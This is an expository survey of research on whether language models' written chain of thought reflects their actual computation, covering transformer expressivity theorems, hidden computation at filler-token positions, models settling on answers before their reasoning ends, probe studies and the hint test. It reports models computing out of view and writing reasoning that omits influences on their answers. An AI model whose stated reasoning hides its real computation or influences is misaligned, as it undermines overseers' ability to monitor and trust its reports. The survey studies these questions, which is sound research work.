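# Whether the stated reasoning of language models tracks what they would compute with more resources

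## What exactly is being compared?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer a question. Whoever runs the model can control how much reasoning it writes, from none to many thousands of words, and can also have it make several separate attempts. People read this reasoning to find out why the model answered as it did, and sometimes to guess what it would answer with more time. But the text may misdescribe the process that led to the answer, and even if it is accurate, the answer may change when the model has more room to reason.

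### How a model arrives at an answer

Language models handle text as tokens, which are usually fragments of words. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the mathematics of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and sends the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. Within each layer, an operation called attention updates the vector at each position using the vectors at earlier positions. After the last layer, the network produces a probability for every token that could come next. One run through the stack is called a forward pass.

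Software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and appends it to the text. The network runs again on the longer text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. Because every token is sampled, the same question can lead to a different text and a different answer on a second try. The context window is the largest amount of text the model can take in at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example.

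Stated reasoning is text in which a model gives steps or reasons for its answer. A chain of thought is stated reasoning that comes before the answer, and reasoning models routinely write one. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (Valluri, Nguyen and Grover, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the model samples reasoning until it produces a marker that ends the thinking phase, then samples an answer based on both the question and the reasoning. An operator can insert that marker early to force an answer from unfinished reasoning, or append words that prompt the model to continue.

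### Three gaps

A run is one sampled piece of reasoning together with the answer it ends in. The reasoning budget is whatever the operator allows for one answer, mainly a number of reasoning tokens, but also a number of attempts and the use of tools such as a calculator. Write $q$ for the question, $b$ for the budget, $r$ for a piece of reasoning and $a$ for an answer. The model's answer distribution is then

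$$p(a \mid q, b) = \sum_r p(r \mid q, b)\; p(a \mid q, r).$$

The formula averages the probability that the model answers $a$ over every reasoning text it might write within the budget. In practice, one estimates this by running the model many times and counting how often it answers $a$. Valluri and colleagues use the same notation more narrowly, for the distribution of answers after the first $b$ tokens of one particular reasoning text. The average over runs is better for studying what a model tends to conclude, since a single text may have taken an unusual turn early on.

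The budget gap is the difference between a model's answers under a smaller budget $b_S$ and a larger one $b_L$. A convenient measure is the total variation distance,

$$\tfrac12 \sum_a \bigl|\,p(a \mid q, b_S) - p(a \mid q, b_L)\,\bigr|,$$

which is 0 when the two distributions coincide and 1 when they have no answer in common. The forecasting gap is the difference between what a model predicts it would conclude after longer reasoning and what it then concludes. The same formula measures it, with the model's prediction in place of $p(a \mid q, b_S)$.

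Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. On a short budget, the model answers A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. On a long budget, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. When asked before the long runs to predict these probabilities, the model gives 0.5 and 0.5. The budget gap is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, and the forecasting gap is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. A forecast of "no change" would have missed by 0.4, so the model predicted part of the shift, but not that B would become the more likely answer.

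These statements are about distributions, and single runs are a poor guide to them. Two short runs of this model disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and a short run and a long run disagree 56% of the time, so finding different answers in one run of each is very weak evidence about the effect of the budget.

The reporting gap is the difference between the reasoning stated in the text and what the model computed under the same budget. No formula of this kind covers it, because it compares prose with a sequence of events inside a network. Researchers usually discuss it in terms of faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasoning reflects the causes of the answer. Each of their tests measures only part of faithfulness.

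The budget gap and the reporting gap can each occur without the other. Suppose a model is asked which of two phone plans, A or B, is cheaper for a given customer. In a short run, it compares the monthly fees, finds A lower, answers A and writes that it chose on the monthly fee. In a long run, it also adds up the cost of the customer's calls abroad, finds that this outweighs the difference in fees, answers B and gives that as its reason. If these calculations really produced the answers, both reports are accurate even though the answers differ. If a model instead picks A on every budget because A is listed first, but always writes that it compared fees, it has a large reporting gap and no budget gap.

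### Why more tokens mean more computation

Writing out reasoning can change a model's answer because a transformer can do little in one forward pass. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026), a company paper on chip design, counts the arithmetic for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers. Generating each token takes about 1.72 billion multiplications, one for each weight. Attention over 16,000 earlier tokens adds another 1.88 billion, for a total of 3.60 billion. A longer context increases the arithmetic in each pass but not the number of layers, which stays at 28 however hard the question is.

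Information also moves through the stack in one direction. The tenth layer at one position can use what the ninth layer produced there and at earlier positions, but nothing from the top layer can return to the first except through the token the model writes. That token enters at the bottom of the next pass, so a result that took 28 layers to compute can be the starting point for 28 more.

A small puzzle shows the effect. A ball is under the second of five cups in a row. Someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 5, then 1 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 3, then 3 and 4, and the model must say where the ball ends up. A model that writes as it goes can write down the ball's position after each swap, "5, 1, 1, 3, 4". Each step is easy because it needs only the latest number and the next swap.

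If the model answers a hundred times without writing any intermediate positions, each attempt uses the same stack of layers and starts again from the question. If one pass cannot follow the list, and the answers scatter evenly over the five cups, a majority vote over the hundred attempts is still a guess. Repetition does help in other circumstances, such as when a single pass already leans towards the right answer or when somebody can check the candidates. "A larger budget" may therefore mean either more steps in sequence or more tries in parallel, and a budget gap under one need not appear under the other.

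A modern model can easily handle five swaps. A network can also shorten the chain by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, so a list twice as long needs only one more round. The fixed number of layers becomes a hard limit only as the list grows without bound, which is the case the theory covers.

### What theorists have proved

Theorists treat the transformer as a device that reads a string of $n$ symbols and answers yes or no, and ask which problems it can solve for every $n$. Without written steps, the answer is a class called TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. This is because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which translate into a circuit of fixed depth.

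Solving the cup puzzle means simulating a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and updates its state with each symbol it reads. Simulating automata in general lies outside TC⁰ if TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe it is smaller, but nobody has proved it.

Written steps change this. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that for $t(n)$ written steps

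$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2).$$

Here $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that some transformer can decide in $t(n)$ steps. $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ is the set that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can decide in time proportional to $t(n)$, and the tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored. The left-hand side means that one written token can simulate one step of a Turing machine. In the construction, each token records what the machine just did. Later passes add up the recorded movements to find the current position of the machine's head, then retrieve the symbol it wrote when it was last there. Together with the results in the Kolaitis and Sengupta survey, this gives the following picture.

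| Written steps for an input of length n | What transformers can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Everything a finite automaton can decide, and nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A short scratchpad barely helps in this setting, and Merrill and Sabharwal could name no concrete problem that a logarithmic number of steps would help solve. A scratchpad about as long as the question helps a good deal.

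The table doesn't show whether modestly increasing an already long budget adds anything. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that it does. For any well-behaved budget $r(n) \ge n$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, transformers with $r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}$ steps can decide problems that transformers with $r(n)$ steps cannot. Chaining the known simulations together only separates $t$ steps from $t^9$. To narrow this gap, they assume that two nearby budgets have equal power and pad the inputs with dummy symbols. The padding extends the assumed equality to successively larger pairs of budgets until it contradicts a known difference. The proof relies on an established theorem about Turing machines and needs no unproved conjecture. It doesn't apply to budgets shorter than the input.

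How far these results apply to a real model depends on the proofs' assumptions. The proofs allow numerical precision to grow with the logarithm of the total text length. To show what transformers can do, Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealised attention that averages over the best-matching positions and ignores the rest, and a slightly generalised form of the normalisation step inside each layer. Their upper limits hold without these two assumptions. The survey lists a 2026 result that transformers with ordinary attention can simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unbounded, so the idealised attention seems less of a concern.

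A larger limitation is that these theorems all concern the best possible setting of the weights, which training may not find. Kolaitis and Sengupta name the link to trained models as a central open challenge. Still, the theory shows that a budget gap can exist for reasons unrelated to evasion or carelessness. For some problems, the short-budget model could not have computed the long-budget answer, however honestly it reported its steps. No theorem can establish how common such problems are among the questions people ask.

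### Tokens that describe nothing

Meaningless tokens can help a language model a little, which suggests that written tokens don't help only by carrying intermediate results. Researchers test this by placing filler, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. The filler is the same for every question, so it contains no information about any of them.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) gave the first clear demonstration that filler tokens can help a model, at a time when commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from them. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained a tiny four-layer transformer on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model is given a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every column, counting only the last digit of each sum. (The strings 10, 73 and 27 qualify.) The model reached 100%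 accuracy with dots, but without intermediate tokens it failed on the harder instances, even with five times as many training steps.

The dots can help because each one gives the model an extra position at which to run its layers. Each dot can add up one pair of strings in parallel with the others, and a later layer can check every pair against the remaining strings. The model learned to do this only when its training data also contained written solutions that broke the puzzle into the same independent pairwise sums. Written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones were not enough.

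That failure fits the theory. Every filler token is the same dot, so it cannot carry a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom, and adding more dots makes the computation wider but not deeper. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that transformers with a polynomial number of blank tokens decide exactly the problems in TC⁰, again under an idealised form of attention. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) extends the result to other kinds of attention and other model widths, provided the model has enough memory per symbol to tell positions apart. Under the usual conjectures, then, no polynomial number of dots will let a transformer track the cups through an arbitrarily long list of swaps.

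The evidence has changed a lot since 2024. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer competition mathematics problems immediately. Adding filler raised its score from 45% to 51%, without any special training. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested thirteen models using the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. Opus 4.5 rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained about seven points on multiplication and nothing on arithmetic, and GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either. The largest gain, 30 points for Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is less certain because that model's interface doesn't let experimenters insert the filler themselves, so the result may reflect selection.

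In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what happens at the filler positions in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. They then applied the network's final read-out step to the vectors in its middle layers to see which token each vector already favoured. Unlike a probe, which is a small trained classifier, this method needs no extra training. When the task was to add two facts, the first number appeared early in the dots, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. In the runs that failed, both numbers appeared but the sum did not.

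A number that a researcher can read off may still not affect the answer, so Brauer and colleagues ran a further test. They took pairs of questions with the same number to add but different facts, and copied the stored attention data at the filler positions from the first question into the second. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to about 11th place among the candidates for the second, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. This is fairly direct evidence that the model works on the particular question at positions where the text shows only dots.

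I would not be safe, however, to credit every gain from filler to hidden reasoning.

In one case, multiplication on Qwen3-235B without worked examples in the prompt, Baherwani and colleagues found that the gain from filler tokens persisted when they blocked the filler positions from reading the question. That gain did not come from computation about the question; the extra tokens may simply have changed how attention spread over the text. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to about 12 points on multiple-choice tests, mostly in smaller models, but also sharp losses for most models from one kind of padding token. The gains are also small compared with those from written reasoning on the same problems.

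Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* gives a rough sense of how much a model can work out without written steps. Answering immediately, Opus 4.5 solved half of the mathematics problems that would take a human contestant about 3.5 minutes. That figure is uncertain because the model itself estimated the human times.

On the reporting gap, Pfau and colleagues raised the worry that an ordinary chain of thought could work partly as filler, with the model doing computation that its sensible text doesn't describe. The filler experiments show that models can do this, but not how often they do it while writing normal prose. One comparison suggests that written steps can match the computation as it happens. When Brauer and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 write out its steps for the systems of equations in a fixed format, each intermediate value appeared inside the network right before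 the position where the model wrote it down.

Some designs drop the readable text. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains a model to reason in a short series of abstract tokens that have no meaning in ordinary language. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, analyse two designs that go further. Coconut feeds the final vector of one pass directly into the next, with no token in between, and a looped transformer sends its whole output through the same layers again, so both add depth, which dots do not.

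Xu and Sato model a problem as a network of small calculations, some of which depend on others. A written chain does them one at a time, so it needs about as many steps as there are calculations. A sufficiently large latent model can do all the independent ones together, so it needs only as many rounds as the longest chain of dependencies. However, written reasoning can use the randomness of sampling to estimate certain quantities that, under standard assumptions, a deterministic latent model cannot. A latent model leaves no prose to check against its computation, but its budget gap is just as easy to measure, by comparing its answers after ten rounds and after a hundred.

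## Has the model already settled on its answer while it is still reasoning?

If a model can add two numbers while writing only dots, it can presumably also reach an answer while it is still writing a comparison of the options. Part of a long chain of thought may then describe a choice the model has already made.

Let $r_t$ be the first $t$ tokens of one run's reasoning, and let $p(a \mid q, r_t)$ be the model's probability of answer $a$ given the question $q$ and that reasoning. The run has settled by token $t$ if its final answer is already the most probable one and stays so for the rest of the run. The second condition is needed because an answer can be the most probable for a while and then be overtaken. The definition applies to a single run, and another run on the same question may settle just as early on a different answer.

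### Three ways to read an unfinished run

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of finding out which answer a run is heading toward. The simplest is forced answering, which cuts the reasoning off with an early end-of-thinking marker so that the model must answer at once. They also wrote the opening of the answer and recorded the probability of each of the four options. This directly estimates $p(a \mid q, r_t)$, the probability of each answer if the model is stopped at that point, but it cannot show that the model had an answer before the interruption. The network runs a few more passes between the cut and the answer, and on an easy question those may be enough to work it out from scratch. Models also don't normally end their reasoning so abruptly, and small models seem to handle it badly.

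Researchers can look for a settled answer without altering the run by using a probe, which is a small classifier. They record a model's activations during many runs, train the probe to predict the answer each run ended in, and then apply it to unfinished runs. If the probe succeeds on new questions, the activations carry information about the eventual answer. But the model may not be using that information, and the probe may be combining clues that the model has not yet combined. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a different probe might have succeeded. When Boppana and colleagues gave a probe the activations at a single token, it predicted R1's final answer 32% of the time, barely above chance. A probe that could weigh all the tokens so far reached 88%. As a control, they trained the second kind of probe on random labels, and its accuracy fell to chance. This doesn't rule out the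 possibility that the probe works out the answer itself, because random labels contain nothing that could help any probe on new questions.

The third method uses only the text. A second language model reads the reasoning so far and names the answer it points to, which shows what an attentive reader could have learned by then. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash and told it not to solve the question itself, to treat a review of the options as neutral, and to abstain rather than guess too early. With less cautious instructions, it would have named answers sooner, so some of its delay comes from the prompt.

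### Recall questions and graduate science

*Reasoning Theater* tested two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad multiple-choice exam that mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Boppana and colleagues trained the probes on MMLU questions and applied them unchanged to GPQA-Diamond.

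On MMLU, the probe and forced answering identified the eventual answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, while the text reader reached similar accuracy only later. The best probes on R1 did better than chance even before the model had finished reading the question. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is internally confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still looking for one.

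To quantify this, they compared how steeply each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning. They fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, took the difference between the two slopes in each successive 5% of the run, and averaged these differences. With position running from 0 to 1, the result is 0 if both accuracies rise at the same rate, and 0.4 if the probe's stays flat while the text reader's rises by 40 percentage points.

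| Model and test | Probe against text reader | Forced answering against text reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1 shows a very clear contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, but GPT-OSS doesn't. GPT-OSS's value on GPQA-Diamond is about half its value on MMLU, which suggests a good deal of performative reasoning on hard questions too. The MMLU-trained probe was also less accurate for GPT-OSS on GPQA-Diamond, averaging 51% against 68% for R1, but forced answering, which needs no training, gave a similar result.

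The measure compares only slopes, so a text reader that trailed the probe by a constant 30 points would still score 0. R1's 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond therefore means that the text reader improved at nearly the same rate as the probe, although the probe stayed somewhat ahead.

The averages combine different kinds of runs, as two MMLU questions show. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe gave R1's eventual answer more than 90% throughout, starting at the first step. The other question asked for the output of a line of Python 3. The probe's confidence in an answer that fits Python 2 rose to 90%, but at step 38 R1 wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched answers. Even a well-calibrated probe is wrong one time in ten when its confidence is 90%,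 and in this run the later reasoning changed the answer.

The same comparison across model sizes suggests that whether a question is "easy" depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues ran the MMLU test on four smaller models trained to imitate R1, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Averaged over the whole run, probe accuracy was 55%, 64%, 72% and 73%, against 88% for R1 itself. With the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A small model has less of the answer stored in its weights and has to work more of it out. The trend is rough, though. The best probes for the three middle sizes behaved much alike over the run, and most of the 14-billion model's probes failed, possibly for training reasons. The small models also differ from R1 in how they were made.

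### Does "wait" mean that the model is still undecided?

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider". Boppana and colleagues found that such steps were less common in runs where the probe was confident of the model's answer throughout. In 215 of 522 R1 runs on MMLU, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never dropped below that. About 2.0% of steps in these runs contained a reconsideration, a sudden realisation or a correction, compared with 4.5% in the other runs. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 5.3% and 9.6%. If these steps were part of the performance, they should be equally common in both groups.

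So the phrases carry some information about uncertainty. But Boppana and colleagues also write that they occur "almost exclusively" in runs with large shifts in the probe, and a rate that falls by about half does not support that. They also could not reliably tie the phrases to particular moments. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a 20-point shift in the probe as elsewhere. This relation disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, results for GPT-OSS conflicted, and the pattern changed with the size of the window. A "wait" in a chain of thought therefore suggests that the run is somewhat less likely to have settled, but gives little indication of when it will.

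In early exit, the operator stops the run once the probe's confidence passes a threshold and uses the probe's answer. The headline savings are up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. The detailed results for R1 differ, with 68% saved on MMLU at a 95% threshold and 50% saved on GPQA-Diamond at an 80% threshold, each keeping 97% of the original accuracy. The GPQA-Diamond saving is large given how closely R1's text reader and probe moved together on that test, but the answer can be readable from both the text and the activations long before the reasoning ends.

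### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point where that stretch begins. They cut each run after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$ in whatever answer it gave after sentence $i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence that produces the largest rise,

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

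Every run has a largest rise in confidence, so the boundary is meaningful only if that rise is much larger than the others. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, it was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and confidence was mostly near either its starting or its final level. Before the boundary, the model sometimes gave other answers with fairly high confidence and later dropped them, but after it the answer almost never changed.

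The boundary usually came well before the end of the reasoning. Across four tests of mathematics, logic and science, Gemma 4 26B reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. These percentages depend on both how long a model takes to find its answer and how much it writes afterwards. A model that finds an answer in 1,000 tokens and then checks it for 4,000 has its boundary at 20%. If it checked for only 250 tokens, the boundary would be at 80%, even though it took just as long to find the answer. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than the difficulty of the task, but part of the difference between families may come from how much they write after finding an answer.

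Their sample also differs from the one in *Reasoning Theater*. They discarded every run in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, as well as runs in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This removes the recall questions, on which Boppana and colleagues found that the model settled earliest. The remaining runs show that a model can settle on an answer well before it finishes reasoning, even when it needed some reasoning to reach that answer.

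It does not show that the model concealed anything, because the boundary may often be the sentence where the model first writes its result. The rest of the run would then be redundant, but someone reading the text would learn the answer as early as a probe could detect it.

### A step-by-step comparison of text and activations

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the written reasoning lags behind the model's internal answer, using nine open models and seven reasoning tests. At each step they applied the network's final read-out to its inner layers, as Brauer and colleagues did with the filler dots, and counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. They then checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

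Agreement varied widely between tests. It was 91% for Llama 3.1 8B on PrOntoQA, which tests explicit logical deduction, and 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, which requires finding a path through a network of facts. Differences between the main models were not statistically significant, which fits poorly with the large effect of model family that Scalena and colleagues found. Qwen2.5 models trained on R1's reasoning also did not differ consistently from the ordinary versions. Their agreement was 11 points lower at 32 billion parameters, mostly because of one test, 6 points higher at 14 billion, and almost the same at 7 billion.

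Measuring agreement against the correct answer is a problem because the model may be heading for a different one. A model that never finds or writes the correct answer would count as agreeing with itself at every step. This may partly explain why 7-billion-parameter models score about 80% agreement on GPQA-Diamond, which is very hard for them.

Li and colleagues also sorted 168,302 mismatches into overlapping types. They classed 58.0% as "confabulated" steps, in which the text and the internal signal disagreed while the signal hardly changed, and interpreted these as text written after the model had committed. Only 1.4% were cases in which the signal settled on the answer at least two steps before the text gave it, and 85% of the confabulated steps occurred without such a case. A signal can stay the same without having settled on the answer early, so the 58% is not a reliable estimate of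 how much reasoning follows a hidden decision.

### Whether the later text does any work

A more direct test is to damage the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Scalena and colleagues took gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on problems from AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, and changed some of the numbers by up to 5 in either direction. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers up to the boundary and removed everything after it, and in 95% when they left the text up to the boundary intact and altered 20% of the numbers after it.

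Damage to the later text is easier to withstand in this comparison, because the model still has the intact solution above it, while a model with a damaged early part has nothing else to rely on. When the share of altered numbers rose to 50%, damage after the boundary changed the answer in 28% of runs. Scalena and colleagues call the later reasoning "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effects of its own, but "redundant" seems more accurate because the model evidently still reads it.

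Li and colleagues got a clearer result for the steps that showed only the confabulated pattern. The final answer did not seem to depend on what those steps contained, whether or not "confabulated" is the right label for them. Replacing their text with other text changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while replacing neighbouring or random steps reduced accuracy more. Cutting the run at such a step also gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting at a random one.

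Altering one step at a time can miss steps that matter. Suppose a model solves a problem and then solves it again by another route. Damaging the second solution changes nothing, because the first still supplies the answer, yet the second would have rescued the model if the first had been wrong. Zhao, Sun and colleagues deal with this by testing each step twice, once with the preceding reasoning $c$ intact and once with a damaged version $c'$. With $s$ for the step and $s'$ for its damaged version, the score is the average effect on the model's confidence $p$ in its answer,

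$$\tfrac12\Bigl(\bigl|p(c,s)-p(c,s')\bigr|+\bigl|p(c',s)-p(c',s')\bigr|\Bigr).$$

A redundant but working check scores low on the first term and high on the second. Even with this allowance for redundant checks, only 6.4% of Qwen-2.5's steps on AIME problems scored above 0.3, and the average was about 0.03. About 12% of its self-checking steps scored below 0.005, as did 21% of those written by a Nemotron model. In some cases where the earlier numbers were damaged, the model ignored a correct check and gave the wrong answer.

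Zhao and colleagues found the influential steps scattered through the reasoning, and somewhat more common towards the end. That is hard to reconcile with a sharp boundary after which the text has no effect on the answer. The two studies used different models and measures, so their results may not conflict, but an ordinary chain of thought probably doesn't divide neatly into a part that affects the answer and a part that doesn't.

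All such tests face a further problem, which Garcia (2026) isolated in *The Last Word Often Wins* using GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Corrupting the last third of a worked solution reduced Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points, but by only 4 points when the closing sentence, "The answer is...", was removed first. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer, so the test had found where the answer was stated rather than where it was computed. When Garcia left the reasoning correct and changed only the closing sentence, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong answer every time. The 32-billion-parameter version did so in only 1% of cases, so the problem is worst for small models, which much of this research relies on.

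### From "decodable" to "decided"

Probes may be vulnerable to a similar confusion. A model that weighs several candidate answers names them as it reasons, and just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information that produces that name. A probe that appears to detect the model's decision may therefore be detecting only the word the model is about to write.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used an artificial reasoning task with several named candidates, one of which is correct. They looked at runs in which Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong candidate first but ended with the correct answer. They trained two probes of the same design at the token just before that first mention, one to predict the candidate about to appear, $M$, and the other to predict the final answer, $F$.

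The probes need different baselines. With $K$ candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds with probability $1/K$. The next mention is always a wrong candidate in this setting, so a probe that had learned only to rule out the correct one would succeed with probability $1/(K-1)$. With five candidates, the baselines would be 0.20 and 0.25. The emission gap compares how far each probe exceeds its own baseline, averaged over questions:

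$$\Delta_{\text{emit}} = \Bigl[\text{Acc}(M) - \mathbb{E}\tfrac{1}{K-1}\Bigr] - \Bigl[\text{Acc}(F) - \mathbb{E}\tfrac{1}{K}\Bigr].$$

The probe for the next mention was right 96.6% of the time against a baseline of 23.4%, and the probe for the final answer 22.1% of the time against 18.6%. This gives

$$(0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) = 0.732 - 0.035 = 0.697,$$

or 0.696 before rounding. Nearly everything the probes could read concerned the word about to appear. Llama-3.1-8B gave the same pattern with a gap of 0.575.

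The timing in Qwen3.5-4B's conclusions fits this too. The probe's accuracy was at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote its final answer there, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after. If the model had made a decision and was still storing it, accuracy should not fall like that, although the decision might be stored in a form that this small probe cannot read. Han and colleagues checked the probe's sensitivity by adding an artificial signal for the final answer to the activations. The probe detected the signal at a tenth of full strength, but the test doesn't rule out a signal that is fainter or encoded differently.

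In an exploratory experiment, researchers replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. The next name changed to the other candidate's in 70% of cases, while the final answer changed in 0.5%, about as often as with no replacement. The model's choice of the next name was therefore at least partly separate from its final answer.

Han and colleagues then repeated the comparison on MMLU questions, using Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on and a probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*, and got the opposite result. Compared with always guessing the most common letter, the probe for the next-mentioned option gained 0.230 and the probe for the final answer gained 0.628, a difference of −0.398. The final-answer probe worked even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, this probe predicted the model's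 wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time, so it was predicting the model's answer rather than solving the question.

This is good support for early settlement on MMLU, from a study designed to challenge that interpretation. It is unclear why the order reversed, because the model, the task, the probe and the positions all changed together. An attempt at a matched comparison failed because the probes for the next mention did not train properly on the artificial task. One plausible explanation is that the model cannot settle early on the artificial task because it has to work out the answer from invented facts, whereas an MMLU answer may be in its memory from the start. Consistent with this, a probe applied before the reasoning began found no trace of the artificial task's answer. Even on MMLU, reading an answer from the model early only predicts how the run will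 end. Showing that the model had decided would also require evidence that the signal controls the answer, and when Han and colleagues tried to steer the answer through their probe, it changed in none of 400 cases.

### Which tasks show early settlement

Models show the least sign of settling early on questions that require several calculations. Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B solve 200 GSM8K problems and forced an answer after each step. Accuracy was 1.5% with no reasoning, 2% after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% for complete solutions. Only 3.5% of the eventually correct answers were available after the first step, and 4.1% for the 7-billion-parameter version. These percentages rest on about four problems each, with margins of error reaching 8.8% and 10.0%, and forced answering may underestimate what small models know, but accuracy clearly rose gradually after the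 first step. A much stronger model could solve many such problems without written reasoning, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with competition mathematics, and might well settle on its answer immediately.

Research on how far ahead models plan supports this. According to Han and colleagues, a 2026 study by Xu and others (unrelated to Xu and Sato's work on latent thought) trained a small read-out to predict later tokens and final answers from activations during reasoning. It could predict precise answers only one or two steps before the end. On tasks like these, cutting the reasoning short removes computation that the answer needs, so we should expect a large budget gap.

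The evidence that a model settles on its answer early is clearest for large models answering recall questions. The probe, forced answering and Han and colleagues' comparison on MMLU all support this. The effect is weaker in smaller models. Han and colleagues barely found it in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning, where their probe was right 29% of the time a quarter of the way through a run, against a baseline of 27%. However, that probe saw only the latest 64 tokens, so it may have missed a good deal.

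Harder science and mathematics questions fall in between, and there the model matters as much as the task. R1's answers on GPQA-Diamond emerged gradually, GPT-OSS 120B's did so less clearly, and Gemma 4 had usually settled within the first quarter of its reasoning, even on problems it could not answer without reasoning. How hard a question looks to a person is a poor guide to when a model will settle on an answer. Whether the model can answer immediately is a better guide, and can be checked by forcing a single answer before it reasons.

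## What does the stated reasoning leave out, and does a larger budget bring it in?

Written steps that contribute to the answer may still leave out something else that influenced it. Nobody can list everything that influences a model's answer, so in the hint test, researchers add one influence themselves and check whether the model mentions it.

### How the hint test works

The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, and the model answers B. The experimenter then asks it again with a cue to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model doesn't switch to D, the experimenter drops the case. If it does, a judge, usually another language model, reads the reasoning and decides whether it mentions the professor. The mention rate is

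$$\frac{\#\{\text{answer moved to the cue and the reasoning mentions it}\}}{\#\{\text{answer moved to the cue}\}}.$$

The two versions differ only in the cue, so the cue presumably changed the answer. A low rate therefore means that the stated reasoning often leaves out a known influence. The rest of the reasoning could still be inaccurate even if the rate is high.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they put biasing patterns into a prompt's worked examples or attributed an answer to an authority. Models followed these cues on a range of reasoning tasks without mentioning them.

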